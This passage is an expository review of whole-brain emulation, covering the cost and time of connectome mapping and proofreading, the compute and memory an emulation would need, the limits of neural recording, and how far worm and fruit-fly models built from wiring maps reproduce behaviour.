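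Testing memory and learning also takes time. To check whether an emulated mouse remembers a maze after a month as well as a real mouse does, researchers have to wait a month for the real mouse. The memo allows for one or two rounds of testing, and a careful laboratory might want to repeat the process on monkeys before scanning a person.

For the human scan, technicians would divide the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. They would embed each block in a gel, then swell, stain and image it, which takes four to five days. With enough equipment they could process many blocks at once, but the memo allows several weeks for chemical preparation regardless of spending.

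A three-month scan would need roughly 64,000 fast microscopes, but manufacturers now make a few hundred similar research microscopes a year. The memo assumes that factories would build them during the work on plasticity. That would be risky, because the mouse tests might later show that the scan needed a different design.

AI already helps with one of the largest tasks in brain emulation, tracing neurons through images of brain tissue. The software drafts the wiring diagram, and people correct its mistakes. In one cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, correcting a whole human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's full-time work for 150 million people.

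Even if the recent tenfold drop in proofreading errors cut human correction time by the same factor, the job would still take 15 million people a year, so the software has to improve much more. Niccolò Zanichelli told the 2023 workshop that machine learning had revolutionised connectomics, but doubted that a static map, or the recordings brain-computer interfaces can provide, would allow a faithful reconstruction of a human brain.

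Other parts of the work will probably speed up less. The memo quotes Max Schons, who expects AI to accelerate some steps enormously but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Suppose a ten-year project is half analysis and half laboratory work. Even if AI made the analysis instantaneous, the project would still take five years.

The estimate also depends on the level of AI it counts from. The memo's heading refers to human-level AI arriving tomorrow, but the reasoning under it assumes that superintelligent AI removes every obstacle that isn't physical. A system that only matched human researchers would need longer, even if companies could run many copies of it. Emulations would also need customers. By then, AI would do most intellectual work more cheaply, so the remaining customers would mainly be people who wanted to preserve a particular person or who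 trusted only human minds with certain decisions. Some of them might settle for an AI that imitated the person convincingly, which could be ready much sooner.

### When a hybrid stops being an emulation

A model can still count as a brain emulation if a few of its values are learned from data. Neuroscientists were fitting equations to recordings from neurons long before modern machine learning, and even a detailed emulation would contain many such fitted values. A more useful test is whether the model still depends on the structure copied from the brain to function.

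Researchers could test this by shuffling the copied wiring and retraining the learned components on the same data for just as long. If the shuffled version thought as well as the original, the system's ability would come from its training, and it would be better described as from-scratch AI. If the shuffled version performed much worse, the copied wiring would matter, but the system might still be a hybrid, because removing the learned components could also ruin its performance.

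*Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?* argues that once an emulation has fast enough links to other programs, people should judge the combined system as one mind. An emulated chemist who looks up a boiling point in a database is still an emulation. But if a language model supplies all her chemistry and she only approves its answers, the combined system may be a human-level chemist while the emulation is not. Disconnecting the language model would show how much she could do alone.

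These distinctions affect which technology counts as first mainly if a hybrid is the first system to reach human level. Suppose a laboratory maps one woman's cortex, fits the synaptic strengths by machine learning and adds an engineered reward system. The resulting system can do nearly all intellectual work a year before any from-scratch AI can. If the shuffled version fails, there is a good case that emulation came first, at least in generic form. Someone who counts only emulations of a specific individual could disagree if the system had few of the woman's memories. If the laboratory had instead trained a network on her behaviour, without mapping her brain, there would be a stronger case that from-scratch AI came first.

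Emulations built by human-level AI can't come first, because that AI must already exist. A distilled emulation can't be the first demonstrated either, because the student model needs a full emulation as its teacher, but it could be the first to affect the economy. A student that ran for $40 an hour might replace millions of workers, whereas a full emulation at $40,000 an hour wouldn't replace many. The student might contain no simulated neurons, even though all its knowledge came from a copied brain. Hanson and Fox's bet counts systems based on emulation, so it would probably favour Hanson in that case, if the student's origin could still be traced.

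## How much of an emulation can be built today

Emulating a brain requires a map of its wiring, recordings of its neurons at work, and a computer that can run the model. Computing is the closest to ready at human scale. Researchers have mapped the wiring of whole fly brains but only about 0.2 percent of a mouse's, and they know how to map more if someone funds the work. Recording is furthest behind, because no existing method could record every neuron in a living mammal's brain.

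Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to better brain models is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. Fruit fly models support this conclusion. The fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, few enough to simulate on a gaming computer, and its wiring is known. Yet models that use this wiring reproduce only a few behaviours, such as feeding and grooming.

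### The wiring mapped so far

In 2018, researchers published images of an entire adult fly brain, detailed enough to show its synapses. They traced 120 neurons to test the images, spending an average of 11.2 hours on each neuron. At that rate, one person working full-time would have needed nearly 800 years to trace the whole brain. The FlyWire project used software to draft the tracing and had people correct it. It finished tracing the brain, which has more than 50 million synapses, after 33 person-years of corrections.

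A map of a fly's brain leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. Earlier projects mapped the brain and the cord in different flies, so nobody could follow a complete path from the eyes to the legs in one animal. The FlyEM team at the Janelia research campus and its partners in Cambridge have since released a map of one male fly's entire central nervous system. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it has about 166,000 neurons, some 33,000 of them in the cord.

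Another project recorded about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish, then scanned the same fish's brain. Datasets like this are especially useful because modellers can compare what each neuron did with how it was connected. They are also expensive. In an essay for Asimov Press, Max Schons wrote that this one had cost more than $10 million since 2019 and that he expected the finished wiring diagram in 2026.

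A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons in roughly 500 cubic millimetres. The largest piece researchers have mapped in full detail is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons. Software found 523 million synapses in it, but by January 2025 people had corrected only about 1,700 of the axons. The next projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres.

The largest mapped sample of human brain tissue is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. It came from a patient who had surgery for epilepsy. Software identified about 16,000 neurons in it, and the original release included 104 whose reconstructions experts had fully corrected.

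### How researchers image and trace neurons

An ordinary light microscope blurs anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, five times the width of the thinnest axons. Electron microscopes show much finer detail. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals and cut it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick. Some machines instead shave 5 to 20 nanometres at a time off a block of stained tissue and photograph each new surface.

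The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. They can record 3.6 billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second in short bursts, but only 100 to 200 million a second on average, including downtime and sample changes. Their greyscale images show the outlines of cells clearly but contain little information about the receptors and other molecules that affect a synapse's strength.

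The 2026 memo's plan for a human scan uses expansion microscopy instead. A gel around the tissue swells in water and pulls the tissue apart evenly. If the tissue swells 16-fold in each direction, two points 20 nanometres apart end up 320 nanometres apart, far enough for a light microscope to distinguish them. Technicians can also attach fluorescent antibodies to particular proteins, so the same sample can show both wiring and receptors. One team identified more than 20 proteins in a single piece of mouse brain.

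LICONN is the leading expansion method for tracing every neuron in a sample. Its developers imaged about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. Nobody has tried expansion on anything close to the size of a human brain, and the gel used to expand the tissue can distort large samples.

Whichever microscope produced the images, the software that traces neurons sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one. Missing and damaged sections cause many of these errors. Correcting the tracing of a single mouse neuron with long, fine branches can take 40 hours.

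Protein barcodes help the software find a neuron again on the far side of a gap. Viruses carry the genes for a set of marker proteins into the living brain, and each neuron makes a random combination of these proteins. Antibodies then reveal that combination along the neuron's whole length. The non-profit E11 Bio used 18 marker proteins in about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus. The barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as it was with a single colour.

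A human brain would need more markers. Twenty-five proteins, each present or absent, give 2²⁵ possible barcodes, or about 34 million. Thousands of neurons would share each barcode, but this matters most when two of them are connected. If a neuron connects to 4,000 others, the chance that one of them has the same barcode is about 4,000 in 34 million, or 0.012 percent. Across 86 billion neurons, that makes about 10 million ambiguous cases, which agrees with the estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues. They note that each neuron's position could resolve some of these.

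Delivering the barcodes is harder. One of the better viruses, injected into the bloodstream, reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells. Neurons also have to make the barcode proteins while alive, so a human donor would need gene therapy before death.

Google Research has tried to automate the corrections instead. Its PATHFINDER system proposes many ways to join the fragments of a neuron. A second neural network, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, scores how closely each result resembles a real neuron. Its developers report that proofreaders using it get through 84 times as much tissue. They measured this on high-quality electron microscope images and published it as a preprint, so it needs confirmation on other data.

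### How the estimate for a mouse fell to $100 million

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published an estimate for mapping the whole mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take 17 years. Schons now thinks the same map could be made in about five years for $100 million, because of expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER.

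Nearly all of this fall in cost depends on proofreading. Free imaging would have reduced Wellcome's total by at most about 4 percent. If PATHFINDER's 84-fold gain held for the entire brain and costs fell in proportion, proofreading would cost between $83 million and $250 million. The $100 million claim therefore holds only if Wellcome's lower figure is right and everything else costs no more than $17 million.

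A second calculation gives a similar result. Schons says that PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If he means an hour of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours. At $10 an hour, the price that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreading, that comes to $74 million.

Imaging would also have to become at least ten times cheaper. Expansion might achieve that, because fast light microscopes cost $175,000 to $250,000 each, while advanced electron microscopes cost $500,000 to $10 million. But Google measured its 84-fold gain on electron microscope images, and nobody has shown that it carries over to light microscope images of expanded tissue. Barcodes could help with those images, but E11 Bio tested them on about a fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. It is too early to count the savings from all three advances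 together.

Schons is less optimistic later in the same essay, where he puts the cost of the first mouse connectome in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. Later ones would cost tens of millions, because the laboratory would already own the microscopes. Even $300 million would be far below Wellcome's total. At $100 million, each neuron would cost about $1.40, while proofreading a rodent neuron now costs about $1,000 by his own figures. The lower price is projected from small tests, and no laboratory has yet achieved it.

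### What a human scan would take

A human brain has a volume of about 1,200 cubic centimetres, or 1.2 million cubic millimetres. With voxels 10 nanometres wide, each cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels. An electron microscope that records 200 million voxels a second, and runs for all 31.5 million seconds of the year, covers

200 million × 31.5 million ÷ 10¹⁵ = 6.3 cubic millimetres a year.

Imaging the whole brain would therefore take about 190,000 microscope-years, or 19,000 microscopes running for ten years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a similar estimate of 30,000 electron microscopes over the same period.

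LICONN images a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours, or about 1.35 cubic millimetres a year. This is slower than an electron microscope, but the work used an ordinary laboratory instrument. ExA-SPIM, a much faster light microscope, records 946 million voxels a second, compared with 17 million for LICONN. It has imaged whole mouse brains, though too coarsely to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's way of preparing tissue, each microscope would cover about 75 cubic millimetres a year.

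| Method | Mouse brain, microscope-years | Human brain, microscope-years | Microscopes for a four-year human scan | Cost of those microscopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy with 91 beams | 80 | 190,000 | 47,500 | $95 billion |
| Expansion, at LICONN's speed | 370 | 890,000 | 222,500 | $67 billion |
| Expansion, at ExA-SPIM's speed (not yet demonstrated) | 7 | 16,000 | 4,000 | $1 billion |

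The table's costs are based on an assumed $1 million for each electron microscope and another $1 million to maintain it for four years. That is near the low end of the range in the 2025 report on brain emulation. The assumed price is $300,000 for an ordinary light microscope, in line with the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition, and $250,000 for a fast one, with no maintenance. The memo's estimates are about $100 billion for electron microscopy and $4 billion for fast expansion. The $4 billion estimate is higher than the table's because it covers 16,000 microscopes that finish in one year.

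Electron microscopy could cost far more than the table shows. Zanichelli and colleagues report that existing machines can cost $1,000 to $5,000 an hour to run, which would put 190,000 microscope-years at between $1.7 trillion and $8.3 trillion. The expansion figures leave out the staff who prepare the tissue, and if each sample needs several rounds of staining and imaging, the microscope time grows in proportion.

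Electron microscope images of a whole human brain would take up about 2.4 zettabytes at two bytes per voxel, or 15 percent of the world's estimated digital storage in 2025. But one compression method shrinks such images 128-fold without harming the later tracing of neurons. It would reduce the total to about 19 exabytes, which a few large data centres could store.

Proofreading is a bigger problem. At the rate Schons gives for PATHFINDER, proofreading a human brain would take about 18 billion hours, or $180 billion at $10 an hour. Even with cheap microscopes, the map would be affordable only if the software needed almost no human help.

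Schons assumes that it soon won't, and still gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome by multiplying his mouse estimate by 1,000. But he budgets tens of billions for the first complete human emulation, an estimate that could be off by a factor of ten. Unless the true cost is near the top of that range, the price of connectome data has to keep falling.

### The Fudan simulation

Computers have already simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China described a network of 86 billion simplified neurons running on 14,012 GPUs, the kind of chip that runs AI models. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, depending on how often the neurons fired. The researchers simulated about five minutes of brain activity, which would take around ten hours at the slowest speed.

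The network had the right number of neurons but not their actual connections. The researchers took the layout from MRI scans of one researcher's brain, at a resolution of three millimetres. A cube that wide contains about two million neurons on average. One type of scan can show that two regions communicate, but not which neurons do so. It gave the probability that neurons in one cube connected to neurons in another, and the researchers generated individual connections to fit those probabilities.

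The model also simplified the brain's parts. It had 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron, compared with about 2,000 per neuron by the usual count for a human brain. Every neuron followed the same basic scheme, adding up its inputs and firing when the total reached a threshold.

The researchers adjusted the model until its activity resembled fMRI recordings of a person judging pictures. The match was close, with a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex and above 0.98 in the regions that received the input. But they had tuned the model to these recordings, and each fMRI reading averages the activity of a huge number of neurons, so many different wiring diagrams could produce the same readings.

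For these reasons, the model is not an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues' minimum definition requires an accurate connectome, which nobody has for a human brain. They treat the Fudan work as a test of whether hardware can handle a network of this size.

The test also showed that communication between chips slows such a network down. The chips spent much of their time waiting for spikes from simulated neurons on other chips. An earlier Japanese simulation of the cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, ran 578 times slower than real time.

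More detailed models are far smaller. An Allen Institute model of mouse visual cortex has about 230,000 neurons. About 52,000 of these have realistic shapes and electrical behaviour, and simpler neurons surround them.

### Why memory sets the cost of an emulation

The 2026 memo's estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 chips per emulation is for running in real time on chips like Nvidia's H100, a GPU common in AI data centres. The calculation starts with a model that divides each neuron into five compartments and updates the brain 10,000 times a second. Each of the 170 trillion synapses takes about eight operations per update, for a total of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The neurons add only about 2 percent. By this count, the calculations would need about 209,000 chips.

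Most of that work is unnecessary. Neurons fire only about once a second on average, so in nearly every update a synapse's state only decays a little. Because the decay follows a known formula, the program can skip a synapse until the next spike arrives and then calculate all the decay since the last one. This takes about 100 operations a second for each synapse instead of 80,000. The neurons still need constant updates, and messages between chips take time, so the memo's central estimate of the overall saving is only 25-fold. With less precise arithmetic as well, about 5,000 chips could do the calculations, including long-term plasticity.

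The program still has to store every synapse, active or not. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses fill 2.7 petabytes. Tracking long-term plasticity raises this to about 5 petabytes, and storing the numbers at lower precision cuts it to about 3.5. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 3.5 petabytes would fill about 44,000 chips, rounded to 40,000 in the memo.

The lower estimates depend on deleting the weakest synapses. If this shrank the data to 2 petabytes, the emulation would need about 20,000 chips by the memo's rounding, and at 1 petabyte it would need about 10,000. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model still works properly after losing so many connections. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the memo's full range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

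Newer chips would reduce the number of chips needed but not the total memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, so about 12,000 of them could store 3.5 petabytes. Schons estimates that a human brain would need 20,000 GPUs, assuming the simplest possible neurons, and the Allen Institute expects an emulation to need roughly an entire data centre. AI companies already operate clusters of this size, but they couldn't run an emulation today because nobody knows what values to store for the synapses.

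### Recording a living brain

Many of those values would have to come from recordings of living neurons. One way to compare methods is to multiply the number of neurons they record at once by the number of samples they take from each neuron per second. Schons's target is 200 samples a second, which is enough to follow most changes in firing.

| | Neurons at once | Samples per second from each | Total samples per second |
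|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, calcium imaging | 1 million | 2 | 2 million |
| Mouse, voltage imaging | 300 | 400 | 120,000 |
| Human, electrode probe during surgery | 100 | 200 or more | at least 20,000 |
| Whole mouse brain, target | 70 million | 200 | 14 billion |
| Whole human brain, target | 86 billion | 200 | 17.2 trillion |

The best mouse recording falls short of the target by a factor of 7,000. That figure assumes 2 samples a second for million-neuron imaging, but Schons gives 20, which would reduce the gap to 700. Even at its full rate, the mouse method would fall short for a human brain by a factor of more than 800,000, and surgeons couldn't use it on a person.

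In calcium imaging, researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows when the neurons are active. The glow changes too slowly to show every spike, and when it is sampled twice a second, many spikes blur together. Voltage imaging can detect single spikes, but in mice it has recorded only about 300 neurons for some 20 minutes. Electrodes time each spike to the millisecond, but they record at most a few thousand neurons in a mouse and damage the tissue they pass through.

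Because brain tissue scatters light, microscopes can't pick out single cells in most of a mouse's brain. In people, researchers can't alter the genes of neurons throughout the brain just to make them glow. The best human recordings come from electrode probes inserted during surgery, which have captured about 100 neurons at a time for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain. For mice, they allow one speculative possibility, "neural dust", which would be tiny sensors scattered through the brain.

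Neural activity is easier to record in small animals, but no recording has covered 90 percent of the neurons in any species. The zebrafish recordings captured perhaps 70 to 80 percent of neurons, sampling them once a second for about two hours. Adult flies have air-filled breathing tubes in their brains that distort the image. After removing the tubes, one team imaged the whole brain 28 times a second, but each sample point was about 10 micrometres deep, more than the width of a typical fly neuron's cell body. Even for the worm, the best recordings cover about half the neurons.

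Recordings also cover only a small part of an animal's life. In the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex described above, researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons for close to 20 hours over six days. That is long by current standards, but a laboratory mouse lives for two or three years. A short recording includes few rare events and little of the slow change that comes with learning. Recordings also miss most chemical signals. A mouse brain contains an estimated 500 to 850 peptides, small protein fragments that include many signalling molecules, and researchers have sensors for only a few.

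Recordings alone often can't show which neuron drives another. Researchers can find out by genetically altering a neuron so that light switches it on or off, then watching how the others respond. A fly brain has about 20 billion possible pairs of neurons, but only about 0.01 percent of them, or about two million, share a synapse. The wiring map shows which pairs these are, so testing them all is conceivable in a fly, but nobody could do the same in a human brain.

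Better recording technology is unlikely to close the gap soon. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the capacity to collect data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that pace, a 7,000-fold improvement would take about 55 years, and light scattering could end the trend earlier. Researchers can scan dead tissue for as long as they like, so they will probably map a mammal brain's complete wiring long before they can completely record its activity. Schons therefore expects emulations of larger brains to rely on inferring what neurons do from their structure and molecules, an approach he calls speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

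## Whether learned models can replace missing biological detail

Where researchers can't measure what a neuron does, they can try to estimate it with machine learning. Small animals are the best test of this, because researchers can record enough of their neurons to check a model's predictions. Models that combine a fly's wiring with very simple neurons already predict some of its reflexes and much of its early vision. But nobody has reproduced the full behaviour of any animal, not even a worm with 302 neurons.

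### Why the worm is still unfinished

John White and colleagues published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans* in 1986, after 15 years of work. Their map combined sections from several worms and contained about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells. Zanichelli and colleagues review the attempts to build a working simulation of the worm from such maps.

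OpenWorm, an open community project that began in 2011, simulates the worm *C. elegans*. Its members connected models of the worm's neurons to a simulated body. Few of the worm's ion channels had been measured, so they estimated the rest from similar channels in other animals. The simulated worm can crawl, but signals pass only from the neurons to the body, so it can't react to what it touches or smells.

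Zhao and colleagues (2024) built a worm model called BAAIWorm, which connects 136 finely detailed neurons, with 14 types of ion channel, to a simulated body with 96 muscles in a closed loop. They checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings from real cells and based the settings of the others on neurons with similar functions. An optimisation procedure then chose synaptic properties that reproduced the correlations between neurons in recordings of real worms. The model zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as a worm does. It needs its synapses and gap junctions to move forward properly, as Zhao and colleagues showed by removing them, but the fitted strengths of these connections may differ from those in a real worm.

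Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled recordings of neural activity from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict the neurons' next readings from earlier ones, without modelling the cells' biophysics or the worm's senses. The predictions stayed accurate for 20 to 30 readings, or up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues extrapolate from how the errors shrank as the training data grew, and estimate that the networks would need recordings from roughly 8,400 worms to predict 180 readings, or about two minutes.

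Progress has been slow partly because recordings are scarce. To measure a worm neuron's voltage precisely, researchers have to cut the animal open and hold it still, and they can record only one or a few cells at a time. Imaging covers more neurons but gives less detail. In one of the larger projects, Atanas and colleagues (2023) recorded about 150 head neurons in each of some 60 moving worms, for 16 minutes per worm, at fewer than two readings a second. The recordings also come from different worms than the wiring maps, and 40 to 50 percent of synaptic connections can differ even between worms of the same age and sex.

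The models also leave out biology that affects behaviour. Randi and colleagues (2023) activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with light and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because some travel outside synapses. The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act on distant cells, and some take effect within seconds. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides.

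These two explanations overlap, because Randi and colleagues discovered the missing routes by making better recordings. The field seems to lack mainly experiments that change one neuron's activity and measure the effect on the rest. Thousands of hours of ordinary recordings would help less, because a synapse-only model fitted to them would still have distorted synaptic strengths. Haspel and colleagues (2023) have proposed systematically activating and silencing neurons to learn how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs.

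The failure to emulate the worm is not strong evidence against emulating other animals, because most of its neurons signal with gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, and it relies unusually heavily on chemicals that spread between cells. But the lack of a faithful model after forty years does show that a complete wiring map isn't enough, even for a nervous system small enough for any modern laptop to simulate.

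### Fly reflexes from wiring and simple neurons

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how far wiring alone could go in a fruit fly. They simulated 127,400 neurons from the FlyWire map and gave every neuron the same equations. Let v be a neuron's voltage above its resting level and g the input it is receiving, both in millivolts, with time in milliseconds. Then

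dv/dt = (g − v)/20 and dg/dt = −g/5.

The voltage v moves towards g, while g fades within a few milliseconds. When another neuron spikes, it raises g by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse connecting the two if it is excitatory, or lowers g by the same amount if it is inhibitory. If v reaches 7 millivolts, the neuron fires and v returns to its resting level. A single spike through one synapse raises v by about 0.04 millivolts at its peak, so about 160 synapses have to deliver a spike at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

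The synapse counts come from the wiring map. Software had predicted each neuron's chemical transmitter from microscope images, and Shiu and colleagues used these predictions to decide whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. They took the other values from earlier work, except for the 0.275 millivolts. They adjusted that value until strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons drove MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

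Activating the sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only 1 of 100 after the team shuffled the strengths at random. The response therefore depends on the fly's wiring, although the team had also used this response to set the model's free parameter.

Better evidence comes from predictions that nobody had tested. Biologists had linked a group of taste neurons called Ir94e to attraction, but the model predicted that they would suppress feeding. It also predicted that bitter-sensing neurons would stop a fly from responding to very strong sugar, but Ir94e neurons would not. Shiu and colleagues used light to activate both groups in living flies and confirmed both predictions.

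The model also worked for grooming, a behaviour the team hadn't used to set the free value. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to the same neuron in the grooming circuit. In the model, only one group activated that neuron strongly, and recordings from flies showed the same difference.

### What the 95 percent figure measures

Eon Systems, the company where Shiu now works, said in an announcement that this model predicted motor behaviour with 95 percent accuracy. Human Progress reprinted the announcement as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, and Futurism repeated the claim. In their paper, however, Shiu and colleagues report that 91 percent of 164 testable predictions agreed with experiments.

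The 95 percent probably comes from one large experiment within those 164. The team activated 106 neuron types one at a time in living flies, watched whether the flies extended their feeding tubes, and compared the results with the model's predictions.

| | Fly extended its feeding tube | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

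The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. But most types have no effect on feeding, so predicting "no extension" every time would have been right about 92 of them, or 87 percent. The stronger evidence for the model is that 10 of the 11 types it picked as causing extension did cause it, whereas 11 types chosen at random would have included only one or two that did.

Without this experiment, 84 percent of the model's remaining 58 predictions were correct. That is impressive for a model with one adjustable value, but the predictions only answered yes-or-no questions about two reflexes, mostly in one-second simulations. Shiu and colleagues don't expect the predicted firing rates to be accurate.

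The errors also show which missing details matter. Every neuron in the model is silent until excited, so inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, whereas inhibition in a real brain can reduce ongoing activity. The model therefore failed for a neuron called Phantom, which probably promotes feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also failed for Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides.

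When Shiu and colleagues made every synapse in their model 30 percent weaker or stronger and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, accuracy fell only to 85 or 88 percent. Getting a transmitter's effect wrong did more harm. The team had assumed that glutamate inhibits, as it often does in flies. When they treated it as excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. A learned component that estimates synaptic strength might therefore work despite moderate errors, as long as researchers know which synapses excite and which inhibit.

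### Virtual flies with trained bodies

In March 2026, Eon released a video of a virtual fly that walked, rubbed its front legs together and drank. The company had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body. According to Futurism, Eon co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called the result a copy of a biological brain and denied that it was "a reinforcement learning policy mimicking biology". Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward.

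The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports, by contrast, that Eon used reinforcement learning to join the parts, training networks to move like a walking fly. The two accounts might be compatible if a trained program moved the legs while the brain model decided when to walk. Outsiders can't easily check this. Eon published the code for the brain model, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the company had not released the new link between brain and body.

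The FlyWire map includes MN9 and other motor neurons that move the feeding tube, so the wiring could plausibly have produced the whole path from tasting sugar to drinking. The map leaves out the ventral nerve cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs. The wiring could therefore have produced a command to groom or walk, but something else had to turn that command into coordinated leg movements.

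Bingni Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington built *The digital sphinx* to show how much a trained component can do. They randomly connected 148 sensors in a simulated fly body to the 82 sensory neurons in a model of the worm's nervous system. They then trained a separate network to imitate the recorded leg movements of real flies by turning the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's leg joints. They didn't change any of the worm's synapses.

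The simulated fly walked realistically using the worm's wiring, even though worms have no legs. Brunton and her colleagues say a randomly connected network could have replaced that wiring, because all the learning took place in the trained network. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the fly body as Eon did might also produce walking. Shiu largely accepted the criticism and said he might prefer to call Eon's fly a "digital twin" or an "embodied model".

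In September 2026, hobbyists built many more virtual flies using the newer map of a male fly, which includes the nerve cord. One developer's fly played Doom. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes how each frame of the game stimulated sensory neurons and the program converted neural activity into game controls. Another fly steered Super Mario but repeatedly ran him into walls.

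In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), Patrick Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. A virtual fly played Beat Saber, a game in which players slice blocks in time with music. Its developer said he had overtrained it on one song and that it couldn't play others. The fly made little use of what it saw, so it had mostly learned a fixed sequence of movements. In other projects, developers trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or changed the strengths of its connections by gradient descent. Mineault thinks the connectome was "beside the point" in those cases, and that a full path from sensation to movement through an unaltered connectome is still a research problem.

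*Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) mentions early tests comparing the fly's wiring with alternatives. In one, the male fly's wiring did better on two artificial tasks than networks in which each neuron had the same number of connections but different partners. In another, it had no consistent advantage. Even a clear advantage would show only that the fly's wiring is a useful design for a neural network, not that the network works like the fly's brain.

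### Training a model of fly vision

We learn more about the brain from training a model when the model has to follow the brain's structure. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues trained a network constrained by the fly's connectome to find settings for its neurons.

One model covers the parts of the fly's visual system that detect motion. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, arranged in 721 repeating columns that match the facets of the fly's eye, and about 1.5 million connections. Most of these neurons don't spike in a real fly, so the model represents their voltages as changing smoothly.

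A model of this size could have more than a million unknown values. Lappalainen and colleagues reduced the number to 734 by assuming that neurons of the same type behave alike. Each type has its own resting voltage and response speed. The strength of a connection is

strength = number of synapses × strength per synapse × (+1 or −1).

The wiring map gives the number of synapses in each connection, and molecular data indicate whether the connection excites or inhibits. Training sets the strength per synapse, which is the same for every connection between the same two cell types.

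The team then trained the model on clips from an animated film to estimate how each part of the picture was moving. A small added network converted the activity of the model's neurons into this estimate. It received only the activity at a single instant, so the modelled neurons had to detect motion by comparing one moment with the next. The added network therefore couldn't perform the whole task by itself, unlike the one in the digital sphinx.

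They trained 50 versions from different starting values without using any recordings of neural activity, and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies of real flies. For 32 types of neuron, biologists already knew whether the cells respond more to light getting brighter or darker. The typical prediction was right for all 32, and the best version was right for 30. The models also identified the two best-known groups of motion-detecting neurons and correctly predicted that the neurons feeding into them don't detect the direction of motion.

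Further tests showed that the model needed both the wiring and the training. With the real wiring and random settings, it predicted responses to brightness well but responses to direction poorly. Models trained on the same task also made poor predictions when they were given only which types of neuron connect, without the detailed pattern of connections.

The best evidence so far that learning can replace measurements of missing biology comes from a study in which researchers supplied the wiring and a goal, and training found settings that predicted what real neurons do. Knowing the goal helped. Nobody could write down a similar training task for a fly's whole brain, let alone for the parts of a human brain involved in planning a career or keeping a secret.

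The visual system is also unusually repetitive. The model has about 700 neurons of each type, so a small number of settings covers many neurons. The male fly's whole nervous system has about 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, according to Popular AI, or about 14 neurons per type. Modellers who extended the method to the rest of the fly would have to find far more settings per neuron.

### Many settings for one connectome

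Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of their model because they expected different settings to perform the task about equally well, and the trained versions did vary. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025) studies this problem in artificial networks, where researchers know the right answer. They created a "teacher" network to represent a brain, then trained a "student" network with the same wiring but different neuron and synapse properties to reproduce the teacher's activity. Even with the correct wiring, a network could often match the teacher's performance on a task while its internal activity differed.

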